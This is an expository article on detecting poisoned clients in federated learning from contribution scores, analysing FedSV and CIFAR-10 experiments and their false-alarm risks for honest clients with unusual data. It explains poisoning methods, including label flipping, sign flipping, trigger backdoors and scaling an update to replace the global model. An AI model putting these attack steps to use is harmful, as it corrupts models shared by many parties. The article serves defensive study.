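# Detecting poisoning in federated learning from client contribution scores

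## Federated learning, poisoning and contribution scores

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties, such as phones, hospitals, banks or rival companies, cannot or will not pool. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines the changes and sends the updated model back. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for mobile phones, whose photos and typed text, including passwords, are useful for training but too private to collect.

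Federated learning keeps each client's data private, so the server cannot inspect the training examples. A client can therefore train on bad data or send a made-up update, and every other participant receives the resulting model. Some defences use contribution scores, which measure each client's effect on the model. Researchers devised these scores to help organisations that train a valuable model together divide the proceeds. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) give MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project among competing pharmaceutical companies, as a real case of such collaboration. A client that damages the model ought to get a low score, so scores already calculated to divide the proceeds seem able to detect poisoning too.

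### One round of training

The server starts round $t$ with a global model, which is a long vector of parameters $w_t$. It picks some clients at random (ten out of a hundred, in most of the digit-recognition experiments by McMahan and colleagues) and sends them $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ runs stochastic gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples: it takes a small batch, works out which change in the parameters would reduce the model's error on that batch, moves a small step that way, and repeats, usually for several passes through its data. It ends up with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and returns it. The server then averages the returned models, and each client counts in proportion to the size of its dataset:

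$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k .$$

Both sums run over the clients in the round. The formula by which a server combines what the clients send is its aggregation rule, and this one is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. Writing $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ for client $k$'s update gives the same rule in a form that is easier to reason about:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

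A client with 600 of the 6,000 examples in a round therefore moves the global model by a tenth of its own update. Weighting clients by their number of examples is justified because, if every client took a single step on all its data, the average would exactly equal the step one computer would take on the pooled data. With many local steps the match is only approximate, and it gets worse the more the clients' datasets differ.

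### How a client poisons the model

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the shared model through a client's data or its updates. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker manipulates training examples and so corrupts the model indirectly, from model poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the learning itself. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall performance, while a targeted one aims to degrade a particular task without affecting the rest.

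Label flipping is the simplest form of data poisoning. The client changes the labels on some of its examples but not the examples themselves, for instance by labeling every airplane a bird. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, point out that a non-expert can do this because it requires no knowledge of the model and no tampering with the software.

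A backdoor makes a model give a wrong answer when its input contains a hidden signal, called the trigger. For example, a malicious client might paint a small white square into the corner of some training photos and label all of them "bird". The finished model then classifies ordinary photos correctly but labels any photo with the square "bird". In the notation of *GShield* (2025), the attacker wants $F(X+\Delta) = y_t$, where $F$ is the model, $X$ a clean input, $\Delta$ the trigger and $y_t$ the attacker's chosen label.

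Sign flipping, or gradient flipping, is a form of model poisoning in which a client trains honestly and then reverses the sign of every number in its update, as the malicious clients in *FedGuard* (2025) do. If honest training would raise a parameter by 0.02, the client reports a decrease of 0.02, which pushes the model in the opposite direction.

Published results differ on how much harm label flipping does. Tolpegin and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 50 clients, five of whom took part in each round. When 10% of the clients relabelled their dog pictures as cats, recall for dogs (the share of dog pictures that the model recognises) fell by about 8 percentage points. With 30% it fell by about 50 points, and with 40% the model recognised no dogs. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), however, cites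 work which found that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until the attack has almost no effect. The experiments in *Federated Art Chase* (2026) also suggest a weak effect. Three malicious clients relabelled 888 of 1,381 training images of circles (64%) as donuts, and after 50 rounds of FedAvg the model mistook only 12.6% of test circles for donuts.

Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. The clients in *Federated Art Chase* fine-tuned a model with its main body frozen. In that case FedAvg comes close to minimising the error on all clients' pooled data, so the model labels circles "donut" only when most circles in that data carry the label. Tolpegin and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch, and with five clients per round, some rounds will have had a malicious majority by chance. In the same circle-and-donut experiments, a backdoor did better with about the same amount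 of poisoned data. The three clients put a trigger on 843 training samples, and the backdoor worked 21.9% of the time, presumably because no honest client had correctly labelled images with the trigger to counteract it.

Overall accuracy gave little sign of the attack in either experiment. The CIFAR-10 model that could no longer recognise dogs still scored 74.4%, against 78.3% without poisoning, and the backdoored model still classified 97.3% of clean images correctly. Most contribution scores are based on overall accuracy or loss, so a well-targeted attack has little effect on them.

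A client that sends arbitrary numbers can do much more. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average withstands even one such client. Suppose the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from $n$ updates $V_i$, and client $n$ wants the result to be some vector $U$. It sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big),$$

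and everyone else's terms cancel. To do this exactly the attacker must know the other updates, which the proof allows. A cruder version manages without them. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a client that simply submitted a backdoored model got nowhere, because the averaging cancelled most of its contribution and the global model soon forgot the backdoor. When the client first scaled its update up by roughly the inverse of its weight in the average, the backdoored model replaced the global one in a single round.

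### Honest clients with different data

An update can also look unusual because the client's data are unusual. Statisticians call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples look like a random draw from one common pool. Federated data are rarely IID. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao et al., 2021) considers three kinds of data heterogeneity. Labels can be unevenly spread, as when a hospital specialises in a few diseases. Inputs can differ under the same label, as handwriting does from one writer to the next. Some clients also have far more data than others. Each client's local training pulls the model towards what fits its own data, so honest updates point in different directions, and averaging them can produce a model far from the best shared one.

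Real federated datasets are hard to get, for the same privacy reasons that make federated learning attractive, so experimenters usually split a public dataset among clients. One method gives each client only a few classes. McMahan and colleagues sorted the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by label, cut them into 200 shards of 300, and gave two shards to each of 100 clients, so that most clients had only two digits. With one choice of training settings, FedAvg needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on this split, compared with 20 on shuffled data.

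The other common way to split data among clients uses the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw a mix of classes $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$ for each client, where $p$ holds the class proportions in the whole population and $\alpha$ sets how closely clients follow them. Every client's mix approaches $p$ as $\alpha$ grows, and narrows to a single class as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. They gave 100 clients 500 CIFAR-10 images each. With five clients per round and one local pass over the data, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% as the clients' mixes diverged, while the same kind of model trained centrally reached 86%. Li and colleagues instead draw, for each class, the proportions in which clients share it, so dataset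 sizes vary along with the mix. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) uses Dirichlet splits for both labels and sizes, and Pejo and colleagues treat $\alpha = 1.0$ as mild imbalance and $\alpha = 0.1$ as severe.

Li and colleagues concede that generated splits may not capture the distributions of real data. A detection method's false-alarm rate on a Dirichlet split may therefore differ from its rate on honest clients with real data.

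### Three scores

Two of the usual scores, leave-one-out and the Shapley value, depend on how well the model would perform if only some of the clients had taken part. Let $v(S)$ be the performance, such as the accuracy, of the model that a group $S$ of clients produces. To measure $v(S)$, the server needs its own labelled validation set and a model for each group. Retraining a model from scratch for each group takes a lot of computation, but within a round the server can approximate the retrained model by averaging the updates it already has from the clients in that group.

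The leave-one-out score of client $k$ is the performance with everyone minus the performance with everyone else:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(k) = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all without } k).$$

With $K$ clients this takes $K+1$ evaluations, but it can undervalue clients with redundant data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning*, describe a group of clients who all hold similar, useful data. Removing any one of them barely affects the model, so each gets a low score, although removing all of them would do serious harm.

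The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, avoids this by asking what client $k$ adds to every group it could join:

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, k} \frac{v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)}{\binom{K-1}{|S|}} .$$

The binomial coefficient counts the groups of the same size, so the formula averages first within each group size and then over the sizes. Equivalently, if the clients join one at a time, the formula gives the change in performance when $k$ arrives, averaged over all possible orders.

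Suppose three clients, A, B and C, train a classifier with ten classes. With no clients, accuracy is at chance, 0.10. A alone raises it to 0.60, as does B alone, while C alone leaves it at 0.10. A and B together reach 0.80, A and C or B and C reach 0.50, and all three reach 0.70. The three clients can join in six orders.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
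| A, C, B | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| C, B, A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.067 |

Each row adds up to 0.60, the total gain from 0.10 to 0.70, so the Shapley values do too. The leave-one-out scores are 0.20 for A, 0.20 for B and −0.10 for C, which add up to 0.30. A and B score lower by leave-one-out than by Shapley value because each makes up for much of the loss when the other is removed. C's Shapley value is closer to zero than its leave-one-out score because C comes first in two of the six orders, when there is no working model to damage.

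The zero point of the scores is partly a convention. Chen and colleagues set the value of the empty group to 0, while the example uses 0.10, the value of a model that guesses. Using 0 in the example would raise all three Shapley values by 0.033, bringing C's to −0.033. A rule that flags every client below a fixed score would have to take this choice into account.

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every group of clients. Three clients form eight groups, counting the empty one, and each further client doubles the number. *FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025), whose detector sorts clients by Shapley value, uses 20 clients, which form 1,048,576 groups. In practice, methods sample some of the joining orders, average over them, and reuse the updates from ordinary training. In the table, A gains 0.50 whenever it comes first, so under purely random sampling, a client that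 happens to come first in more of the sampled orders gets an inflated score. GTG-Shapley, one of the methods that Pejo and colleagues test, draws orders so that every client appears equally often near the front. It also skips rounds in which the model barely improved and stops working through an order once further clients make little difference. The error of the sampled estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. Sampling noise alone can make an honest client and a mildly harmful one trade places in the ranking.

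The cosine score needs no validation set. It compares the direction of client $k$'s update with that of the combined update $\Delta$:

$$\cos(\Delta_k, \Delta) = \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta}{\lVert \Delta_k\rVert\, \lVert \Delta\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The version in Pejo and colleagues, which they call ADP, keeps a running average $\theta_k$ of $1-\cos$ over the rounds and turns it into the score $(1-e^{-1/\theta_k})/(1+e^{-1/\theta_k})$. A client that always agrees with the combined update scores close to 1, one that is always at right angles to it scores 0.46, and one that always pushes in exactly the opposite direction still scores 0.24, so a negative value can never give an attacker away. The yardstick is also the clients' own work. If enough of them are malicious, the combined update points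 where they want it to, and the honest clients are the ones out of line.

The server must see each client's update separately to compute any of the three scores. Some deployments deliberately prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot compute the scores.

Krum, an aggregation rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in place of averaging, scores client updates only by their distances from one another. With $n$ clients, at most $f$ of them malicious, it sums each update's squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest sum.

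### From a low score to an accusation

Pejo and colleagues distinguish misbehaviour detection, which sorts clients into honest and malicious, from contribution evaluation, which gives each client a value on a continuous scale. Using contribution scores to detect malicious clients therefore requires choosing a threshold and justifying it. This is easy enough in the laboratory, where researchers can control which data are bad. Chen and colleagues, for example, measure how a score responds to bad data by computing it for the same client in the same group with and without the bad data, then taking the relative change. In a real deployment, the server operator sees only one of those two scores and does not know which.

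An outlying update does not have to come from an attacker. Blanchard and colleagues include stalled processes and biases in how the data are spread across machines among the causes of the failures that Krum should withstand. The cause hardly matters for keeping training on course, but it matters a good deal to a hospital that the server excludes or that loses its share of the proceeds. C's score of −0.067 would fit a client that flipped its labels and a hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's equally well.

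## FedSV: sorting clients into honest and malicious by Shapley value

FedSV uses the clients' contribution scores to set the boundary between honest and malicious clients. In every round, the server estimates each client's Shapley value, splits the values into a lower and an upper group, and averages only the updates from clients in the upper group. It does not need to know how many clients are malicious, and it compares clients only with one another, not with an earlier run. Otmani and colleagues, who presented the method at an IEEE conference in Denver in June 2024, report that it kept a digit classifier close to its unattacked accuracy while half of the clients were attacking. This result makes FedSV the strongest case for relying on contribution scores alone.

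### Estimating the scores

Like other methods, FedSV samples joining orders instead of trying them all. To keep clients from benefiting by chance from joining early, it draws the orders in pairs, each with its exact reverse. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes this technique as antithetic sampling. A client that joins early in one order joins late in the other, so a large gain tends to be paired with a small one. In the earlier example with clients A, B and C, client A gains between 0.20 and 0.50 depending on the order. Averaging two random orders can put its score anywhere in that range, but an order and its reverse always average 0.30 or 0.35, close to the true 0.333.

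The server also samples separately for each position in the order, a method called stratified sampling. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that this makes the estimate more precise when gains within each stratum, here each position, are similar. Client A always gains 0.50 when it joins first and 0.20 when it joins last, so one sample is enough for each of those positions. The middle position needs more than one sample because A gains 0.20 after B and 0.40 after C.

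Otmani and colleagues derive how many orders $m$ keep the error of a client's score below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$:

$$m \ge \frac{d\, r^2}{4\,\delta\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of clients in an order and $r$ the widest range of gains at any one position. Their own variance formula in fact gives the bound without the factor $d$. If gains at each position stay within a range of 0.1, an error below 0.01 with 95% probability takes 500 orders without the factor and 10,000 with it. Each order needs up to 20 model evaluations, so even the smaller figure can mean 10,000 evaluations in every round. Otmani and colleagues do not report how many orders they sampled, and they leave larger federations to future work.

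The server then smooths the scores over time. Client $k$'s running score in round $t$ is

$$s_k^{t} = a\, s_k^{t-1} + b\,\phi_k^{t},$$

where $\phi_k^t$ is the Shapley estimate from that round. The experiments use $b = 0.7$, and the paper gives no value for $a$. If $a$ is 0.3, so that the weights add up to one, the latest round makes up 70% of the score and the round before it 21%. Such a short memory removes only about a quarter of the random variation from round to round, but it lets a client that stops misbehaving recover its score quickly.

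### One group or two

The server next has to decide whether the running scores form one group or two. FedSV uses k-means clustering, which chooses groups so that the squared distances between the scores and the mean of their group add up to as little as possible. Let $T$ be that sum when all clients form a single group, and $W$ the sum after the best split into two. A second group costs a penalty $\lambda$, so the server splits the clients only if

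$$W + \lambda \le T .$$

Clustering is hard in general but easier here because each client is a single number. *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D* (Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) notes that the best groups on a line never overlap. The server can therefore sort the 20 scores, try all 19 places to cut the list, and keep the cut with the smallest $W$. If the condition holds, it leaves out every client below the cut and averages the rest in proportion to their dataset sizes. Otherwise it keeps everyone. Clients below the cut continue to train and receive scores, so they can return in a later round. At the end, the algorithm outputs the final model and lists the clients below the cut in the last round as malicious.

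The printed algorithm has an error at this step. It picks the cut by arg max, which gives the largest sum of squares, although the objective is to minimize that sum. The sum is largest when the cut falls after the last client, which puts all 20 clients in the lower group and none in the upper. With $\lambda = 0$, the algorithm as printed would exclude every client, so the experiments presumably used the minimum.

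### Sign flipping on MNIST

Otmani and colleagues tested FedSV on MNIST with 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. They divided the clients into ten pairs and gave pair $k$ images of the digits $k$, $k+1$ and $k+2$, wrapping round after 9, so six clients held each digit. Between 4 and 10 clients were malicious. Otmani and colleagues tried Gaussian noise, backdoors and sign flipping, but printed results only for sign flipping, which did the most damage. They describe the other results as qualitatively similar. They ran 20 simulations of 100 rounds for each setting, with $\lambda = 0$ throughout.

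Otmani and colleagues compared FedSV with three aggregation rules that do not use contribution scores. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) define all three in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*. The median rule takes the median of the clients' values for each model parameter. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum scores instead of keeping just one. Multi-Krum must be given the number of clients that may be malicious, so Otmani and colleagues ran it twice, once with the true number and once assuming that half of the clients were malicious.

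With 40% malicious clients, FedSV and the fully informed Multi-Krum had about the same loss as FedAvg without an attack. Multi-Krum with the 50% assumption did worse but still converged, and the median did not converge within 100 rounds. In the next comparison, neither version of Multi-Krum improved the model at all, while FedSV again stayed close to the run without an attack. The share of malicious clients in this comparison is given as 50% in the text but 55% in the caption of the loss plot. A share of 55% would be 11 clients, one more than the stated set-up allows, so the claim that FedSV withstands a malicious majority is less certain than the claim that it withstands 50% malicious clients.

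Otmani and colleagues count a defence as successful if the model reaches at least 80% of the accuracy of FedAvg without attackers. FedSV passed in every run. The FedAvg baseline is the study's only run without attackers, and they use it only to judge accuracy. They do not compare any client's score with the score it would have had in that run.

Multi-Krum, when set to assume that 50% of clients were malicious, did worse when 20% were malicious than when 40% were. Otmani and colleagues trace this to how they assigned the attackers, who held half of all images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Few honest clients held the rest, and their updates lay far from everyone else's, so Multi-Krum never selected them and the model did not learn those digits. The 50% assumption made this more likely. By the definition that Kritharakis and colleagues give, Multi-Krum can average at most $20 - 10 - 2 = 8$ updates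 when it allows for ten attackers, so with only four real attackers it must discard at least eight honest clients each round. A score based on accuracy can avoid this, because an update far from the others still gets credit if it helps the model recognise more digits.

These results measure how good the model is, not how accurately FedSV identifies malicious clients. The paper plots the scores of all clients and describes the malicious ones as distinguishable early in training, but it reports no false-alarm rate. Model accuracy is a poor substitute, because six clients hold each digit and the server can lose several honest ones with little effect on the model. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) does measure detection, but not for FedSV, because it requires compatibility with secure aggregation, which FedSV lacks. It tests one baseline, a cosine score, with 15 clients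 on CIFAR-10 and reports the F1-score, which equals 1 only if a method flags every attacker and no honest client. The cosine score reached an F1-score of 1.00 when the clients' data were IID. On a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.5$, its F1-score fell to 0.74 with three attackers and to 0.38 with seven.

Two features of the experiment also made FedSV's task easier. First, the data split is uneven but nearly symmetrical. Every client holds three digits and every digit has the same number of holders, so honest clients should earn similar Shapley values before any attack. Second, sign flipping ruins the model's overall accuracy, which the Shapley value measures. Otmani and colleagues describe the attack as switching the sign of the weights. If that means the whole model and not just the update, a flipped client roughly cancels out an honest one in the average, and few attacks would be easier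 to see in the scores.

FedSV also depends on data that the server trusts. Otmani and colleagues criticise some earlier defences for requiring a clean, representative validation set, but their own server calculates Shapley values on a set of test images, which serves the same purpose.

### When all clients are honest

With $\lambda = 0$ the server splits the clients in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. Suppose the lower group has $p$ clients with mean score $m_1$, and the upper group $q$ clients with mean score $m_2$. The two sums of squares are then related by

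$$T = W + \frac{pq}{p+q}\,(m_2 - m_1)^2 .$$

The last term is never negative, so the condition $W \le T$ always holds. Since equality meets the condition, the rule would split even 20 identical scores.

For example, five honest clients might have scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Their mean is 0.04, and $T = 0.0004 + 0.0001 + 3 \times 0.0001 = 0.0008$. The best cut separates the first two from the other three. The upper group has no spread, so $W = 0.00005$ comes entirely from the lower group, whose mean is 0.025. The algorithm excludes the two honest clients in the lower group from the average and, if this is the last round, lists them as malicious. If the scores of honest clients scatter symmetrically around their mean, the lower group contains half of these clients on average.

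The published results could not show this, because at least four clients were always malicious, so there was always a real lower group to find. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), which Otmani and colleagues cite, had already raised the objection against earlier defences that always sort updates into two groups and discard the smaller one. When nobody attacks, such a defence may remove many honest models.

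A positive $\lambda$ can prevent the false alarm. In the example, the split reduces the squared deviation by $0.0008 - 0.00005 = 0.00075$, so with $\lambda = 0.001$ the server keeps all five clients. But Otmani and colleagues give the condition in two forms. In the one used here, $\lambda$ is an amount of squared deviation, while in the other, $W \le (1-\lambda)\,T$, it is a share of $T$. The two forms are equivalent when $\lambda = 0$, but with $\lambda = 0.001$ the second would still exclude the two honest clients, and it would keep them only if $\lambda$ were above 0.9375. Anyone using FedSV with a penalty therefore has to choose a form before setting $\lambda$.

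The harder problem is choosing $\lambda$. Kamgar-Parsi and Kamgar-Parsi (2025), in *Number of Clusters in a Dataset*, note that there are no principled guidelines for setting it, and derive limits for idealised clusters that are equally large, round and well separated. The penalty $\lambda$ must be larger than the reduction in clustering error from splitting one genuine cluster in half, and smaller than the reduction from separating two genuine clusters.

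For FedSV, those limits depend on how widely the honest scores spread. Suppose 20 honest clients have scores spaced evenly between 0.03 and 0.07. Cutting them in half saves 0.002. If four of the 20 are instead attackers with a score of 0, separating them from the 16 honest clients saves 0.008. Any $\lambda$ between 0.002 and 0.008 therefore gives the right answer in both cases. Now let the honest scores range from 0.01 to 0.09, with the same mean. Halving an entirely honest federation then saves 0.008, so $\lambda$ must be larger than that. With four attackers at 0, the best cut moves up to about 0.04 and saves 0.0125. A penalty between 0.008 and 0.0125 would still split the clients, but the server would exclude about six honest clients along with the four attackers. No value of $\lambda$ fixes this, because the penalty determines whether the server cuts but has no effect on where the best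 cut falls.

To measure how much honest clients' scores vary, the server needs scores from a run it knows to be clean, since any other list may already contain attackers. The right penalty may also change during training. If the server uses the accuracy of the model at the start of the round as the value of the empty group, the Shapley values in a round add up to that round's gain in accuracy, which shrinks as the model approaches its best. Differences between clients are then likely to shrink too, so a penalty that suits the first rounds may be too large for the server to flag anyone in the last.

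Splitting clients into only two groups can also fail when attackers are present. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two groups may be too few if attackers behave in different ways, because some of them can end up in the same group as honest clients. In FedSV, one attacker with a very low score can cause the server to miss others. Suppose one attacker scores −0.30, three milder attackers score 0.00 and six honest clients score 0.05. The best cut puts only the first attacker in the lower group, giving $W = 0.005$, whereas putting all four attackers there gives $W = 0.0675$. The server therefore excludes the first attacker but includes the other three in the average, and it does so in every round as long as the scores stay like this.

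Other defences handle the number of groups differently. Kritharakis and colleagues measure each client's model separately by its loss on data that the server trusts. They assume that honest clients have IID or similar data and always split the losses into two groups, so their method has the same fault as FedSV with $\lambda = 0$. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) starts with the most trustworthy client, adds the others to the trusted group in order of an error measure, and checks for a large relative jump in the error. If there is no jump, all clients stay in one group. In its experiments, this excluded fewer than 1% of honest clients in the worst case. The method also depends on an assumption about how honest clients differ, namely that their errors rise without large jumps.

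### Honest clients at the bottom of the list

A fixed threshold avoids the forced split, but honest clients with unusual data can still get low scores. Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, add up each client's Shapley values over the rounds and set its weight in the average to zero if the total is negative. In each round the server trains the current model for a few steps on 500 validation images of its own. Kuznetsov and Wang measure a group's worth by how close its average update is to the result, not by accuracy.

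Kuznetsov and Wang tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. Fifty had IID data, 30 had uneven data from a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.1$, and 20 were malicious and had systematically swapped their labels. All 20 malicious clients ended with a weight of zero, but so did many of the 30 honest clients with uneven data. The rest of those 30 kept weights comparable to those of the IID clients. The method reached the highest accuracy of the four compared, but flagging every client with zero weight as malicious would wrongly include many honest ones. Kuznetsov and Wang do not use the weights this way, and interpret a zero as a sign that the client's updates added little.

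FedSV's MNIST split also has no client that is the only one holding a class. Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024), in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, call such clients Mavericks and give the example of the few hospitals with data on a rare disease. They trained a digit classifier with five honest clients, only one of which held a certain digit. The model was more accurate with this Maverick than without it, yet the Maverick's average Shapley value was considerably lower than the others'. FedSV with $\lambda = 0$ would still have had to split the five into honest and malicious, and would most likely have excluded the Maverick, along with the only data on that digit.

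Yang and colleagues propose computing the Shapley value separately for each class and giving more weight to classes that the model still recognises poorly, which raises the Maverick's score. They have not tested the method against attackers, and they warn that a malicious client could pose as a Maverick.

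## Five clients on CIFAR-10: honest clients that score below attackers

Every FedSV test included attackers, so the results could not show how low an honest client's score can fall. Pejo and colleagues trained models with and without an attacker, and scored every client by Shapley value and, separately, by cosine. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs, a small neural network and five clients, and repeated each experiment ten times. Five clients is realistic for a federation of companies, where legal and technical obstacles keep membership small. Pejo and colleagues add that most scores approach zero as more clients join, so they lose their meaning in large federations.

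The experiments were designed to show how the aggregation rule affects the scores, not to test a detector, so the paper sets no threshold and reports no false-alarm rate. Its tables can still be used to compare honest clients with attackers. When all clients had the same kind of data, the cosine score clearly separated the attacker from the rest. When the data were unequal and nobody attacked, three honest clients had lower cosine scores than either attacker had in the other runs.

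### How the experiments calculate the scores

The Shapley score is GTG (Guided Truncation Gradient), which Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed in *GTG-Shapley* (2021). It rebuilds the model of a group $S$ from the updates $\Delta_k$ that the server already has:

$$w_S = w_t + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n_S = \sum_{k \in S} n_k .$$

The weights add up to one within each group, so a client with a fifth of the data has a weight of one fifth in the full federation and a weight of one when it is alone. A harmful update should therefore do visible damage in the small groups.

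Pejo and colleagues measure each rebuilt model by its loss on the server's validation set. They skip rounds in which the loss improves by less than 0.0002 and use fewer than three quarters of the 120 orders in which five clients can join. Five clients form only 32 groups, so the server could evaluate every group instead of sampling orders. The approximation seems sound. On MNIST with ten clients, Liu and colleagues found that GTG stayed within 0.01 of the exact Shapley values in four of five data settings, all except the one in which clients held different mixes of digits.

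*Fast-Convergent Federated Learning with Adaptive Weighting* (2020) introduced the cosine score, ADP, to speed up training on uneven data. Clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction as the combined update get more weight in the average. ADP is a running average over rounds, so one unusual round has little effect late in training.

The two scores have different scales, and Shapley values can be negative. Pejo and colleagues therefore shift the scores where necessary and divide them by their sum, so that the five clients' scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. An average client gets 0.2. The resulting scores are purely relative, so if one client's score falls, the others' scores rise even if those clients have not changed their behavior.

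The shift also affects how far apart the clients' scores are. In the earlier example, A and B had Shapley values of 0.333 and C had −0.067. Adding 0.067 to each and dividing by the total gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding 1 instead gives 0.370, 0.370 and 0.259. The order is the same, but C now looks much less unusual. Pejo and colleagues call their shift a minimum offset correction but do not give its formula, so the gaps between Shapley scores in their results are hard to interpret. The order of the clients within a run is more reliable.

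### One attacker, equal data

In the attack experiments, all five clients had IID data, and one malicious client flipped either its labels or the sign of its gradients. The table gives the scores under FedAvg. The figures after ± are presumably standard deviations over the ten runs.

| Attack | Cosine, honest clients | Cosine, attacker | Shapley, honest clients | Shapley, attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
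| Label flipping | 0.203 | 0.188 | 0.191 to 0.222 | 0.192 ± 0.041 |
| Gradient flipping | 0.214 | 0.145 | about 0.20 | 0.184 ± 0.042 |

The cosine scores varied by at most 0.002 between runs, so even the label flipper's small deficit of 0.015 stands out. The gradient flipper scored lower still, but not close to zero, because ADP cannot go below 0.24 before normalisation. Pejo and colleagues conclude that ADP is a highly effective tool for detecting misbehaviour. The results support that for one attacker among clients with matching data.

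The Shapley scores do not separate the attacker from the honest clients. The label flipper scored 0.192 on average, and one honest client scored 0.191. Honest clients scored only 0.010 higher than the label flipper on average, about a quarter of the label flipper's variation between runs. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, a given honest client would score below the label flipper in a third to half of runs, and below the gradient flipper in about a third. These estimates are rough because the scores must add up to 1 and so are not independent.

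An unfavourable shift cannot explain this, because squeezing the scores together would shrink the variation between runs in about the same proportion. The result is also the opposite of FedSV's, where sign-flipping clients had visibly lower Shapley values from early in training. One possible reason is how the experiments cut the calculation short. Liu and colleagues' GTG stops working through a joining order once the absolute difference between the current group's performance and the full group's is small. The condition printed by Pejo and colleagues instead keeps a client's place in the order only if the signed change in performance exceeds a small positive threshold. If their code follows that condition, it leaves out either the harm clients do or the good, depending on the sign given to the loss. Either omission would make it harder to distinguish attackers from honest clients by their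 scores.

### No attacker, unequal data

In another experiment, all five clients were honest, but their data came from a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.1$, the severe setting. One client held more than half of all the images and another held 6%. The table shows the scores under FedAvg, and an extra column gives each cosine score divided by the client's share of the data.

| Client | Share of data | Cosine score | Cosine score ÷ share | Shapley score |
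|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 0.170 | 0.92 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 51.1% | 0.556 | 1.09 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 14.0% | 0.128 | 0.91 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 0.054 | 0.89 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.091 | 0.88 | 0.219 |

The cosine score mostly reflects how much data a client has, which is odd for a measure of direction. The formula that Pejo and colleagues print has no term for dataset size. Its values can only range from 0.24 to 1, a factor of about four, yet client 2's score is ten times client 4's. The scores were probably also multiplied by each client's share of the data, as in *Fast-Convergent Federated Learning with Adaptive Weighting*, where a client's final weight is its data share times a factor that depends on the angle. This would produce the pattern in the table, with the angle accounting only for the differences in the fourth column. Client 2 is highest there too, presumably because it supplies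 half of the combined update and so resembles it most.

The Shapley scores barely respond to the imbalance. The client with half of the data has the lowest score, but the differences are no larger than the variation between runs of 0.019 to 0.030. Pejo and colleagues suggest that ADP measures the quantity of a client's contribution and GTG its quality. Pejo (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* that no single metric is adequate. In that study, the dimensions of contribution were largely independent, and no client was best in all of them.

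Shapley scores are not always flat when clients hold different amounts of data. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, trained more than 20,000 federated models without attackers. Under FedAvg, when dataset sizes differed strongly, the Shapley scores were much closer to the clients' data shares than equal scores would have been. Geimer and colleagues' clients differed mainly in dataset size, whereas those of Pejo and colleagues also had different mixes of classes. Geimer and colleagues also divide the scores by their sum without shifting them. Either difference could explain why they found a strong link with dataset size and Pejo and colleagues found none.

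### A single cut-off for the cosine score

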